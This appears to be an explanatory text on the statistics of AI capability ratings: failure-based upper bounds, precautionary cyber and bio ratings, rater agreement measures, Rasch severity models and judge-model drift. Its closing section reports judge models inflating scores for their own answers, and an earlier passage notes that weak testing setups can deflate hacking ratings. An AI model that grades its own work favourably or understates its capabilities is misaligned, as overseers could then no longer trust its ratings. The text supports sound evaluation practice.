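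A cut-off such as "20 steps out of 32" is hard to interpret because two models could both reach it while one is stuck at an obstacle it can never pass and the other ran out of time. It is better to tie the level to a named milestone that matters in itself, such as finishing the simulation, and to state how often the model must reach it. Step counts can then show how close other models are to that milestone.

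### Ruling a level in and ruling it out

Showing that a model has reached a level is usually easier than showing that it hasn't, because a genuine success shows that the model can do a task at least sometimes, while a failure may have many causes other than a lack of ability.

A run of failures still puts a limit on how often the model is likely to succeed. If its true success rate is p, the chance of n independent failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

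p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After no successes in 10 tries, the 95% upper bound on the model's success rate is about 26%. A model that succeeds about a quarter of the time would still fail ten times in a row in about one test out of twenty. After no successes in 60 tries, the bound drops to about 5%, and lowering it to 1% takes 299 failures without a success. Ruling out a 10% success rate, the example Irregular uses, takes at least 29 such failures at the same confidence level.

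The tries also have to be independent and cover the right tasks. Sixty tries at one task provide a lot of evidence about performance on that task, but very little about performance on the fifty-nine others the tester could have chosen.

Even then, the bound covers only the prompts, tools and computing power that the testers tried. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much computing power alone can matter. On five tests in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, they gave models 5 to 30 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt, which was 10 to 1,000 times the usual budget. They also let the models submit answers repeatedly, and in some runs told them whether each answer was correct. On several tests, including a set of very hard mathematics problems, scores kept rising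 well beyond the usual budget. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so a small fixed budget may understate their ability more than that of older models.

When AISI tested GPT-5.5 with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the model solved five of AISI's six longest cyber tasks every time. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare new models with older ones, and states that results under it understate what models can do. Those results are useful for following a trend but not for ruling out a capability.

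A negative result can also go out of date quickly. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the 32-step simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second simulation, where the earlier version had failed, in 3 of 10. AISI notes that such jumps can come from a later version of the same model. A developer that ruled out a capability in April would have needed to test again in May.

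The increase from 3 to 6 finished attempts is weak evidence that the newer version is better at the first simulation, because the exact 95% intervals for the two success rates overlap a great deal (about 7% to 65% and about 26% to 88%). Finishing the second simulation is a clearer sign of progress.

A successful test is also limited evidence for a level. AISI's simulations lack active defenders, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The results are therefore enough to assign a level defined by attacks on small, weakly defended networks, but not one that requires success against well-defended networks.

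One way developers try to strengthen negative findings, described by the Frontier Model Forum, is to compare a new model with an earlier one they have already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on relevant tests, they can infer that it is also below the danger threshold. This works best far from the threshold, because close to it a small gain in score may reflect a real increase in danger.

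Some developers use the performance of human experts as a cut-off. When novices using the model do much worse than experts with doctorates on key technical tasks, these developers take this as evidence that the model hasn't made up for the novices' lack of expertise. This assumes that the risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level. If a team with half an expert's skill could already do serious harm, the cut-off would be too high.

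A safety margin allows for elicitation methods that testers haven't thought of. If a developer considers a 30% success rate dangerous and expects better prompts and tools could double a model's success rate within a year, it should act at 15%. The Forum reports that developers may also treat a result as valid only for a limited time, since users often find better techniques soon after a model's release.

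### Precautionary ratings

Developers often have to choose safeguards before they know whether a model has reached a given level. Some then apply the higher level as a precaution. OpenAI did this in 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology. In February 2026 it did the same for cybersecurity, treating its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as "High".

OpenAI's next decision, on GPT-6 Astra, went through three stages in less than a month. It concerned the "Critical" level, the one above High. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs*, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

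On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, based on internal tests from the previous few days and expert judgement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that this was not yet a Critical rating. OpenAI nevertheless paused work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra may meet the threshold. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the company now believed Astra met it, the first of its models to do so.

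OpenAI says it moved Astra from "cannot rule out" to "Critical" because it had gathered more evidence. The move doesn't show that Astra improved in August. The important safeguards began with the first announcement, so the precautionary finding already had much of the effect of a rating on how OpenAI handled Astra internally.

"Cannot rule out" describes a range of possible abilities. If a level's cut-off is a 10% success rate, a model with no successes in 60 tries is below it, at least for the elicitation that the testers used. A model with 6 successes in 10 tries is above it, because the lower end of its confidence interval is 26%. But a model with no successes in 10 tries could be on either side, and a cautious developer would treat it as if it had reached the level.

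That last model may have no ability in the tested skill. A precautionary rating means that the evidence doesn't rule out the capability, not that anyone has observed it. It can result from too little testing, since the same model would fall below the cut-off after 50 more failures. A count of models that have reached "High" should list precautionary ratings separately, or it will mix models that have shown the capability with models for which developers couldn't rule it out.

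Precaution is still sensible when one possible mistake is much worse than the other. A developer that treats a harmless model as dangerous loses time and money, and its customers lose some useful features, but if it treats a dangerous model as harmless, other people may suffer serious harm. The Forum gives the same reason for testing too many models in depth rather than too few.

Raters also need to know which wording of the threshold applies. The Critical description in the Free Press Journal requires a model to work "without human intervention", whereas OpenAI's September announcement used the phrase "without a person guiding each step". The second may just be a plainer summary, but a model that needs help twice during an attack would meet the second description and not the first.

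Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and it found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the lower one, CB-1, but not CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. To establish that the model has reached CB-1, Anthropic only has to show that it gives the kind of help the threshold describes. To establish that the model has not reached CB-2, Anthropic has to show that a determined and skilled user couldn't get more help from the model than the testers did.

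### OpenAI's research intern

A developer can also announce that a system has reached a single milestone, without placing it on a scale. In September 2026, in a post called *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set the research priorities.

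The definition combines what the system can do with how much supervision it gets. OpenAI's evidence also combines the two. Press coverage of the announcement reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. This doesn't contradict the claim, because the definition allows for human direction, but "direction" could mean either a clear assignment at the start or a researcher stepping in to rescue the work halfway through.

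Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks, and people intervene in 33 of those 60. Its success rate with help is 60%. Without help it would be at least 27%, and possibly higher, because the agent might have completed some of the 33 anyway. If the cut-off is 50%, the agent passes with help, but we can't tell from these results whether it would pass without it. The company could find out by running the same tasks again without intervention.

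The tasks may also be too short. If four to eight hours is the time a person would need, it is less than "a few days". If it is the time the agent worked, a person might need much longer for the same tasks. Results on tasks that take skilled researchers several days, with a record of every intervention, would be more direct evidence for the milestone.

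## Measuring whether raters agree

The company's new description of level 4 requires 100 faults whose reports describe only the symptom and whose repairs involve several files. Someone has to pick those faults before Heron attempts any repairs, leaving the easier ones for level 3 and the harder ones for level 5. If two engineers sort the same faults differently, Heron's rating will depend partly on which of them built the test. An agreement study measures the size of this problem.

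### Setting up the study

The sample should include borderline cases, because raters seldom disagree about the others. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, classified 55 papers by how they measured agreement between raters, and had three AI models classify them separately. The disagreements clustered on papers with mixed evidence, such as those that reported a suitable statistic alongside a raw percentage. The same four raters would have looked more reliable if the sample had contained only clear cases. Too many borderline cases would make raters look less reliable than they are, so the company should record how it chose the sample and report the results for borderline cases separately.

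Each engineer then rates every case without seeing the other's ratings. They can practise together on a few cases first, as long as those cases don't count towards the result. They can discuss their disagreements afterwards, but the company has to calculate agreement from the ratings they gave before the discussion.

Some raters should be people who did not write the rubric. The writers remember what they meant by "several files", so they may agree on cases that the wording alone would leave open for later users.

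If the rubric has several dimensions, each needs its own agreement figure, because an overall figure doesn't show which dimension's description needs rewriting. In *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), reviewers scored three AI systems on seven dimensions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.44 overall, but 0.58 for the dimension on limitations and only 0.35 for reproducibility.

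### Calculating agreement

Suppose engineers A and B each sort the same 100 faults into levels 3, 4 and 5.

| | B: level 3 | B: level 4 | B: level 5 | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: level 3 | 32 | 8 | 0 | 40 |
| A: level 4 | 6 | 27 | 7 | 40 |
| A: level 5 | 2 | 5 | 13 | 20 |
| Total for B | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |

Exact agreement is the share of cases that both raters put at the same level, here 32 + 27 + 13, or 72%. Agreement within one level also counts the 26 faults they rated one level apart, for a total of 98%. A high figure is easy to reach on a three-level scale, because only a 3 against a 5 counts as a miss. Engineers who assigned levels at random, in the same proportions as A and B, would agree within one level 84% of the time.

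Exact agreement also includes some luck. A and B each put 40% of the faults at level 3, so random sorting would make them both choose level 3 for 16% of faults (0.4 × 0.4). Level 4 adds another 16% and level 5 adds 4%, for a total of 36%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed exact agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here κ = (0.72 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36), or 0.56. The engineers achieved 56% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

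Plain kappa treats a 3 against a 5 as no worse than a 3 against a 4. Quadratic-weighted kappa gives larger disagreements more weight:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼoᵢⱼ)/(Σ wᵢⱼeᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²/(k − 1)²

where oᵢⱼ is the observed share of cases that A puts at level i and B at level j, eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, and k is the number of levels. With three levels, a disagreement of one level has a weight of 0.25 and a disagreement of two levels has a weight of 1. The observed total is 0.26 × 0.25 + 0.02 × 1, or 0.085. By chance, 48% of the faults would be one level apart and 16% two levels apart, for a total of 0.28. The weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.085/0.28, or 0.70.

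Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. As *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data-quality measures for medical AI, points out, alpha works for any number of raters and copes with missing ratings. The ordinal version doesn't assume that the levels are equally far apart. It sets the distance between two levels by counting half of all ratings at each of them plus every rating in between. A and B gave 200 ratings in total: 80 at level 3, 80 at level 4 and 40 at level 5. The distance from 3 to 4 is therefore 40 + 40 = 80, from 4 to 5 it is 40 + 20 = 60, and from 3 to 5 it is 40 + 80 + 20 = 140. The average squared distance between the two ratings of the same fault is 1,720. Between two ratings drawn at random from the 200, it is about 5,789. Alpha is 1 − 1,720/5,789, or 0.70.

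Which statistic to use depends on the raters and the scale. Caban recommends plain kappa only when the same two raters rate every case and the categories have no order. If the categories are ordered, he recommends weighted kappa or ordinal alpha for two raters, and ordinal alpha for larger or changing groups.

Raters should choose between plain and weighted kappa before they see the results, because the choice can change the conclusion. For *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters judged seven ways of governing AI systems on a four-point scale. They agreed exactly on five and were one point apart on the other two. Plain kappa was 0.53 and quadratic-weighted kappa, which the raters' instructions had specified in advance, was 0.74. With only seven cases, changing a single rating would have moved the weighted figure by about 0.13.

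These statistics differ from a correlation. If B always rated one level higher than A, their ratings would correlate perfectly without ever agreeing. Similarly, in *An AI Co-Data-Scientist*, reviewers agreed strongly on which systems were better, but some consistently gave higher scores than others. Agreement on the ranking may be enough to choose the best system, but a capability rating also has to get the level right.

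### When most cases fall at one level

Suppose A and B sort another 100 faults, most of them easy. Each engineer puts 80 at level 3, 15 at level 4, and 5 at level 5. The rows of their table are (67, 12, 1), (12, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 3).

| | Mixed sample | Mostly level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 72% | 72% |
| Agreement within one level | 98% | 98% |
| Exact agreement expected by chance | 36% | 66.5% |
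| Cohen's kappa | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Ordinal alpha | 0.70 | 0.25 |

The raw percentages are identical, but kappa drops from 0.56 to 0.16 because two engineers who say "level 3" most of the time will often agree by chance. The drop reflects a real problem, as these engineers can't be relied on to find faults for a level 4 test. Of the 15 faults that A put at level 4, B put only 2 there.

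The same effect can make competent raters look poor when the sample contains few cases that test them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which two raters each pass 90 of 100 items and give the same verdict on 90. Chance would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is only 0.44. If both passed every item, kappa would be undefined (0 divided by 0), and the sample would not show whether they can recognise a failure. It therefore helps to publish the full table of ratings with the coefficient and to add more cases from the rare levels.

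### Two studies from 2026

Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, tested whether outsiders could apply their rubric for identifying chatbot answers that offer comfort in place of the practical help the user asked for. Raters imagine deleting the purely supportive sentences and judge whether a useful answer remains. They score each answer from 0 to 3 on three dimensions: whether it advances the user's goal, whether it recognises practical obstacles, and how far comfort has displaced help.

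The two authors scored all 4,134 answers from 18 models without knowing which model wrote which. Two outside raters, recruited online, scored 191 answers chosen to cover every subject and type of scenario. Two judge models (AI models that assign ratings) scored every answer. The table shows the quadratic-weighted kappa for the 191 answers.

| Comparison | Advances goal | Recognises obstacles | Displacement |
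|---|---|---|---|
| One author with the other | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| One outside rater with the other | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Outside raters' average with authors' scores | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Outside raters' average with judge models' average | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.49 |

The outside raters agreed with each other almost as well as the authors did. Ariel and Laban consider this the more important result, since people who develop a rubric together agree "almost by construction". The outside raters' agreement is good evidence that others can apply the written instructions. But the authors also wrote the scenarios and decided each user's goal, and the outside raters' scores don't show whether other people would have made the same decisions.

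The judge models did worst on displacement, the quality the benchmark is meant to measure. Ariel and Laban therefore use them to screen new models and rely on people for published comparisons. Ordinal alpha for all six raters together was 0.715, 0.737 and 0.648 on the three dimensions. These figures combine authors, outsiders and machines, so the pairwise figures are needed to show which raters caused the disagreement.

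The benchmark in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) has 615 questions from business school cases. A judge model marks each answer against a checklist based on the instructor's solution. To check the marking, three people with experience of grading business cases each wrote their own checklist and graded the answer with it before they saw the automated checklist or score.

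Human and automated scores were within ten percentage points of each other in 40% of comparisons, and pairs of human scores were that close in 46.7%. Patel and colleagues conclude that the judge model agrees with people nearly as well as people agree with each other. However, these figures come from only ten answers. Three graders scoring ten answers make 30 pairs of human scores, so 46.7% is 14 pairs. If the 40% also comes from 30 comparisons, it is 12, a difference of two. The study is too small to show whether the judge model is as good as a human grader or much worse.

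Matching human agreement is also a weak standard here, because most pairs of graders were more than ten points apart. On one answer, their scores ranged from 0% to 100%. The judge model was 6.4 points more lenient than the human graders on average. If that leniency applied equally to all models, it wouldn't change their order, but it could push a model over a cut-off.

The graders later called 96% of the automated scores acceptable or mainly acceptable. This is weaker evidence than their blind grades, because by then they had read the judge model's reasoning, which may have persuaded them.

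Ariel and Laban's raters shared a rubric, so their agreement shows how consistently people can apply it. Patel and colleagues' graders wrote their own, so their scores also reflect different ideas of what a good answer contains. A company could use the first design to find vague wording in its rubric and the second to find out whether other experts would have written a similar one.

### How much agreement is enough?

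Many papers use labels that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, in which a kappa above 0.41 is "moderate" and one above 0.61 is "substantial". By these labels, the two raters in *Beyond Training* had moderate agreement before weighting and substantial agreement after it. Klaus Krippendorff, who developed alpha, set stricter minimums of 0.80 for reliable conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones.

Caban calls using the Landis and Koch labels as a standard for judge models a "category error", because the labels come from behavioural research with human raters. He proposes minimum alphas of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety, bias and risk, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a developer may release a model. A higher minimum makes sense when more depends on the result. But his tiers are based on Krippendorff's limits, which also come from research with human raters, so his objection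 applies to those limits too. The difference between 0.67 and 0.70 is also too small for most studies to detect. For example, an approximate 95% interval for plain kappa on A and B's first 100 faults runs from 0.42 to 0.70.

Caban's own study shows how to report agreement that is too low. Alpha across his four raters was 0.83 for which statistic each paper used, but only 0.54 for whether the paper used it properly. He had judged that 80% of the papers used an unsuitable statistic, reported it incompletely or had none. Because 0.54 is below his own minimum, he reports the four raters' range, 61% to 84%. He puts more weight on a simpler finding, that 26 of the 55 papers reported no chance-corrected statistic. Neither result is an estimate for the whole field, because he chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure.

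Lowering the threshold is a poor response to low agreement. Caban cites a study by Jafari and colleagues in which three psychiatrists rated the safety of chatbot answers about mental health. Their alpha was −0.20, meaning they disagreed more than chance would predict. He argues that such a result shows the construct needs a clearer definition. Experts may also truly disagree about what a safe answer is, in which case a tighter rubric would produce agreement by adopting one side's definition.

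Whether A and B agree well enough depends on the company's purpose, so no general threshold can settle it. The company can check more directly by testing Heron on the faults that each engineer put at level 4. If Heron repairs 90% of A's set and 88% of B's, the choice of engineer makes no difference to the rating. If it repairs 85% of A's set and 74% of B's, the rating depends on who sorted the faults, even if the engineers' kappa was above 0.80.

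### Can validity be calculated as a product?

Caban also proposes a formula for tests of AI agents, in which flaws at three stages combine:

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ is how closely the test's tasks match the capability the test is meant to measure. V₂ is how closely results with simulated users match results with real ones. V₃ is the agreement between raters, or between an automated grader and people. If the three values are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, the validity of the whole test is at most their product, 0.42.

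Suppose each of the three values is the share of tasks that are sound at that stage. Multiplying them gives the share that are sound at all three stages, 42%, only if the flaws at each stage are independent. If the flaws overlap as little as possible, the share is 25%. If they overlap as much as possible, it is 70%, so the upper limit is the smallest of the three values rather than their product.

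The formula also requires all three values to measure the same thing, but V₁ is based on a distance between two sets of tasks, while V₂ and V₃ are different kinds of agreement coefficient. An alpha of 0.75 doesn't mean that 75% of the ratings are correct. The formula is also wrong about how reliability limits validity. In classical test theory, the highest possible correlation between a score and the thing it should measure is the square root of the score's reliability, so a reliability of 0.64 allows a correlation of up to 0.80.

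Finally, the formula assigns validity to the test rather than to an interpretation of its scores. Caban describes the bound as a conceptual model and "not a proved theorem", but elsewhere calls it "mathematically correct" and says it holds even when the stages share biases. It doesn't always hold, as the overlapping flaws above show. He also had no value of V₃ for any of the benchmarks he examined, so he couldn't calculate their totals. His warning that several moderate flaws can add up to a serious one is still sound, but researchers shouldn't use the formula to quantify the combined effect.

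### When raters agree and are wrong

Agreement statistics detect only the mistakes that raters don't share. Caban gives the example of an automated grader that marks any answer to "What is the capital of France?" as correct if it contains the word "Paris". It would accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time, and a second copy of the grader would agree with it perfectly.

Judge models can share subtler mistakes, since many of them learned from similar text. In a company preprint, *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used five judge models from different families to rate chatbots' emotional support and reported an ordinal alpha of 0.91. But on a separate set of conversations between people, the rank correlation between the rubric's scores and human ratings was only about 0.40, or 0.15 by a measure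 that handles tied scores better. Huang and colleagues argue that human ratings of emotional support are too inconsistent to serve as a standard. If so, neither the low correlation nor the judge models' agreement with each other establishes whether their ratings are correct.

People share mistakes too. Suppose A and B read only the fault reports and never open the code. When a report is vague, both assume the repair will involve several files and rate the fault at level 4. Some of these faults turn out to be a single wrong character in one file. More engineers working from the same reports would probably agree with A and B, so the company needs a different kind of evidence. It can have someone repair a sample of the faults and count the files they had to change.

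## Detecting inflated and deflated ratings

Engineers A and B mistakenly put the one-character faults at level 4, so a model that fixed them would get a higher rating than it deserved. This is an example of rating inflation, which means that ratings are higher than the performance warrants or rise without a matching rise in performance, and deflation is the reverse.

Developers can benefit from ratings that are too high or too low. A high rating for coding helps to sell a model, but a high rating for hacking may oblige the developer to pay for safeguards or delay a release. A developer therefore has reason to test coding with its best prompts and plenty of computing power, and hacking with a basic setup and a few attempts. This can inflate the coding rating and deflate the hacking rating even if nobody falsifies a result. Outsiders can look for this by comparing the tools, prompts and number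 of attempts behind the two ratings. But a motive doesn't show that a rating is wrong, and many errors arise without one.

### Estimating a rater's severity

Some raters steadily give lower ratings than others for the same performance. Examiners call this severity, and its opposite leniency. A common way to measure it is the many-facet Rasch model, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) traces to work by Linacre in 1989:

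log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

P_k is the probability that the rater chooses level k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the level just below. θ is the AI system's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and α is the rater's severity. τ_k is the step difficulty, which is how hard it is to get from level k − 1 to level k regardless of the task or rater. The logarithm is natural, and all four quantities are on the same scale, in logits. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses the same form for ratings of written summaries, with the summary's quality in place of ability and the dimension being rated in place of the task.

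Suppose a model has an ability of 2.0, the task a difficulty of 0.7, the rater a severity of 0.5 and the step to level 4 a difficulty of 0.8. The right-hand side is zero, so the rater is as likely to choose level 4 as level 3. If the rater were 0.8 units more lenient, the right-hand side would be 0.8 and the odds of level 4 over level 3 would be e^0.8, or about 2.2 to 1. Between these two levels, the more lenient rater would choose level 4 about 69% of the time.

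The same leniency has much less effect on clear cases. If the first rater would choose level 4 over level 3 in 95% of cases, the lenient one would do so in about 98%. Rater severity therefore mostly distorts the ratings of models near a cut-off.

The statistical model can separate severity from ability only if raters share some cases. Suppose rater A rates only Heron's test records and rater B rates only those of a rival model, and the averages are 3.6 and 3.1. Heron may be better, or A may be more lenient. The formula fits both explanations equally well, because adding the same number to a model's ability and to its only rater's severity leaves θ − α unchanged. If A and B also rate 20 of the same records, and A's ratings are 0.5 higher on those, leniency accounts for the whole gap between the two models. Not every pair of raters has to overlap, because A and C can be compared through B if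 each shares cases with B.

Even then it finds only differences between raters. If everyone on the panel is too lenient by the same amount, their estimated severities will be equal and the leniency will go undetected. Setting the zero point requires information from outside the panel, such as cases whose correct level is already known. The usual version also assumes that a rater's severity stays constant from the first case to the last, an assumption that *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* criticises.

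In *Using large language models to evaluate ethical persuasion text*, Barney, Wind and Krishna (2026) applied the many-facet model to three older judge models, which rated speeches and other texts from 1 to 10. Their severities ranged from −0.64 for WizardLM, the most lenient, to 0.53 for GPT-3.5, the most severe. If GPT-3.5 was equally likely to choose either of two levels, WizardLM would choose the higher one about 76% of the time.

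The analysis also found that several steps in the scale were in the wrong order, with the step into a higher level easier than the step below it. The level between the two steps is then never the most likely rating for any text, so it adds little information. Barney and colleagues merged the ten levels into four.

They also removed texts and prompts whose ratings fitted the model badly, which left 415 of 503 texts. The model then explained 38% of the variation in ratings, up from 25%, but the removals and the shorter scale make those two figures hard to compare. *Rating the Raters* (2026) is stricter, treating poor fit as information about the raters, the items or the construct. That seems safer for capability ratings, because the cases that a judge model rates erratically may be the ones where its ratings can't be trusted.

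Researchers can use a related method to check for severity and favouritism together. In *Skewed Score*, a paper from AISI, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) predict each score from the grader, the model that wrote the answer and, where needed, the combination of the two. The grader term captures severity, and the combination term shows whether a grader is unusually generous to a particular model, such as its own.

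Dubois and colleagues show the value of correcting for differences in graders' severity, using simulated data in which people score answers higher than automated graders do. Krippendorff's alpha is below zero, which suggests that the graders hardly agree. Alpha rises substantially once the researchers subtract each grader's average score, so most of the disagreement came from consistent differences in severity. A company can correct scores for such differences, but if its raters disagree at random, it needs more raters or a clearer rubric. Because the data are simulated, the example shows that the method can distinguish these two problems, but not how often real graders differ consistently in severity.

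### How much severity varies in practice

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judge models from four developers score 977 practice essays for Brazil's school-leaving exam and 1,400 English essays. Each judge scored each essay at least three times, and Sunkavalli registered the main hypotheses before collecting the data. On the Brazilian scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 points below them. All 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so someone who chose a judge by correlation would not have noticed the 219-point gap between the most lenient and most severe judges.

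Two trained people scored each set of English essays, and their averages differed by about 1% of the score range. The highest and lowest averages among the judge models were 15% to 33% of the range apart. Part of this gap is expected, because the extremes of 11 judges (one had become unavailable) will be further apart than two people. When Sunkavalli compared standard deviations instead, severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much among the judge models as between the two people.

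Judge models do not always inflate ratings. Eleven of the 12 judges were harsher than the human scorers of the Brazilian essays, whereas the judge model that Patel and colleagues used for business cases was more lenient than the human scorers in that study. Severity also depends on the rubric's wording. Rewording the English rubric changed the order of the judges considerably, although rewording the Portuguese one barely changed it. Marking essays is also different from rating software repairs, so a company would have to measure its judge's severity on its own rubric.

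The obvious correction is to have people score a sample and subtract the judge's average error. Sunkavalli tested this on a harsh judge with a pass mark of 600. Before correction, 56% of all essays passed by the human score but failed by the judge's. A correction based on 100 essays cut this to 10% but raised the share that wrongly passed from 1% to 16%. About a quarter of the essays were still on the wrong side of the pass mark, because subtracting an average doesn't correct disagreements over particular essays. Having the judge score each essay again doesn't help much either, since it mostly repeats its errors.

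People also use scales differently. In *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026), four people rated 200 descriptions of job tasks from 0 to 100, where low scores meant judging work and high scores meant producing it. They didn't see each other's answers or the tasks' occupations. Their average scores were 55.5, 66.3, 68.8 and 74.3. Gan counts scores of 36 to 64 as "mixed" and scores of 65 or more as "execution", so one person's average was "mixed" and the other three were "execution".

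Two people's scores for the same task differed by 23.8 points on average. A typical pair's overall averages differed by only about 10 points, so much of the disagreement was about particular tasks and would remain after correcting for how each person uses the scale. Averaging the four people's scores helped more, raising reliability from 0.48 for one person to 0.79 for the group. Gan doesn't treat that average as the truth, since reasonable readers can understand the same task differently and there is no outside standard for who is right.

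### Halo and avoidance of extremes

A strong first impression can affect every dimension of a rating, which examiners call a halo. If Heron explains its repairs fluently, an engineer may also give it higher marks for its code and tests. An early blunder can lower all the marks in the same way.

High correlations between dimensions don't prove a halo effect, because a good model may really be good at everything. Researchers therefore look for correlations that remain after allowing for overall quality and rater severity. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that judge models showed at least as much halo as trained human raters. But it compared scores from different essay collections, and a later check on the same essays found no judge with more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved.

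A simple remedy is to have the judge rate each dimension in a separate request, so that it doesn't see the marks it has already given. This roughly halved the halo effect in Sunkavalli's test of six low-cost judge models. With human raters, the company could have a different engineer rate each dimension.

Raters who avoid the top and bottom levels inflate the ratings of weak systems and deflate those of strong ones. On the Brazilian essays, Sunkavalli's judges averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth and 216 points below them for the strongest fifth. Some of this pattern would appear even with unbiased judges, because the essays with the highest human scores include some that the human scorer overrated, and a second scorer would tend to score those lower.

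To allow for this, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one person's scores and compared the judges' scores with the other person's. The judges still compressed the scale on two of the four sets, but not on the third, and they stretched it on the fourth. A company should therefore test for compression on its own cases. If its judge compresses the scale, a better model's improvement will look smaller than it is. Subtracting the average error from every score won't fix that, because the error differs between weak and strong models.

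### Drift and blind re-rating

Raters can become more lenient or more severe over time. Engineers who have watched AI models improve may come to expect more of a level 4 repair, or grow used to the models' mistakes and stop penalising them. Judge models change abruptly when a developer releases a new version. In Sunkavalli's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same Brazilian essays 133 points less on average than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite gave 125 points more than Nova Lite. All five version changes in the study shifted severity. If a company had rated Heron with the older Sonnet and its successor with the newer one, the successor could have scored lower even if it was just as capable.

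The company can detect drift by mixing old test records with new ones, removing names and dates, and having its engineers rate them all. Suppose last year's model had an average rating of 3.0 and this year's has 3.6. If the engineers re-rate 20 of last year's records and their average rises from 3.0 to 3.4, then two thirds of the apparent improvement comes from a change in how the engineers rate.

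Twenty records give only a rough figure for the drift. If the changes in rating have a standard deviation of 0.6, the 95% interval for the drift runs from about 0.1 to 0.7. The new model's real gain could then be anywhere from zero to 0.5 of a level, even before allowing for chance in the new ratings. In Sunkavalli's data, re-scoring 20 essays had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

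Re-rating works only if the company has kept the full records, including the original ratings. The original judge may also be unavailable, as happened when a provider withdrew access to one of Sunkavalli's judges during the study. Human judges may remember a striking case and repeat their earlier rating, which hides the drift, so it is better to use ordinary cases and leave several months between the two ratings. The comparison can show that the standard has changed, but not which set of ratings was right.

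### Judge models that favour their own output

A judge model may give inflated marks to answers that it or a related model wrote. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a judge giving its own answers higher marks than others isn't enough to show inflation, because its answers may be better. Researchers need a standard that doesn't depend on the judge.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used tasks that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes a given test. They measured how often a judge passed work that had failed the check, then divided the rate for the judge's own work by the average rate for work from unrelated models. If a judge wrongly passes 12% of its own failures and 4% of other models' failures, the ratio is 3. A judge that wrongly passes 12% of everyone's failures is lenient but doesn't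 favour itself, so its ratio is 1.

On a coding benchmark with 5,685 tests, eight of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. The ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its large ratio doesn't mean it made many mistakes. Those mistakes matter for a rating only if they are enough to move the judge's own score across a cut-off.

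On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded on fairly subjective criteria, Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did. Because no program can check these criteria, the researchers used the majority verdict of five judge models as their standard. Some judges showed the opposite bias. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, was less likely to overrate its own answers than those of unrelated models.

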